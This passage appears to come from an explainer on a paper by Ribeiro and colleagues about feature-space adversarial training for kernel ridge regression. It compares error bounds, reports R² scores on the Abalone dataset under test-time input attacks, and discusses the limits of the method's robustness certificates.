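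| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.42 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 30 | 240 | 1,922 | 960 |

The new method's bound is always four times the bound for ideally tuned ridge regression. It is lower than the bound for untuned ridge regression only when s is below about 7% of B or more than 14 times B. The method does adapt, but the proofs don't show an advantage at moderate noise levels. These are upper bounds, so actual errors may rank differently.

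In experiments on several regression datasets, the default setting performed at least as well as cross-validated ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues still chose the kernel width by cross-validation, but they searched five settings, compared with 20 for ridge regression.

They also attacked the inputs at test time. The table shows results on Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish. The scores are R², the share of the variation in age that the model explains. A negative score means the model does worse than always predicting the average age.

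| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack, 0.1 | Attack on every feature, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, cross-validated λ | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space, default ε′ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space, ε′ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space, ε′ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Trained on Euclidean input attacks | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |

The first two rows show why clean performance is a poor basis for choosing a robust model. The two models perform equally well without an attack, but one explains 1.5 times as much variance as the other under the Euclidean attack. Setting ε′ to 0.1 gives the best result against the strongest attack but lowers the clean score by a third. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend shrinking ε′ as the dataset grows if the goal is clean performance, and keeping it fixed if the goal is robustness.

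The model in the last row performs surprisingly poorly for one trained on input attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise, so a better-trained version of this baseline might close some of the gap.

The closed-form loss is an upper bound on the worst-case error for any input change whose kernel distance is at most ε′. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, ε′ = 0.01 covers input changes of length up to about 0.01. The paper's conversion would give 0.1 because it uses ε′ where the definition of kernel distance gives ε′².

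This guarantee covers the loss on training points. Ribeiro and colleagues offer no certificate for individual predictions on new inputs and leave classification to future work. If someone used the sign of the trained function as a classifier, the function-norm certificate would apply to it at test time, but the sorting certificate for flipped labels would not, because λ and the weights depend on the training errors, which makes the score nonlinear in the labels.
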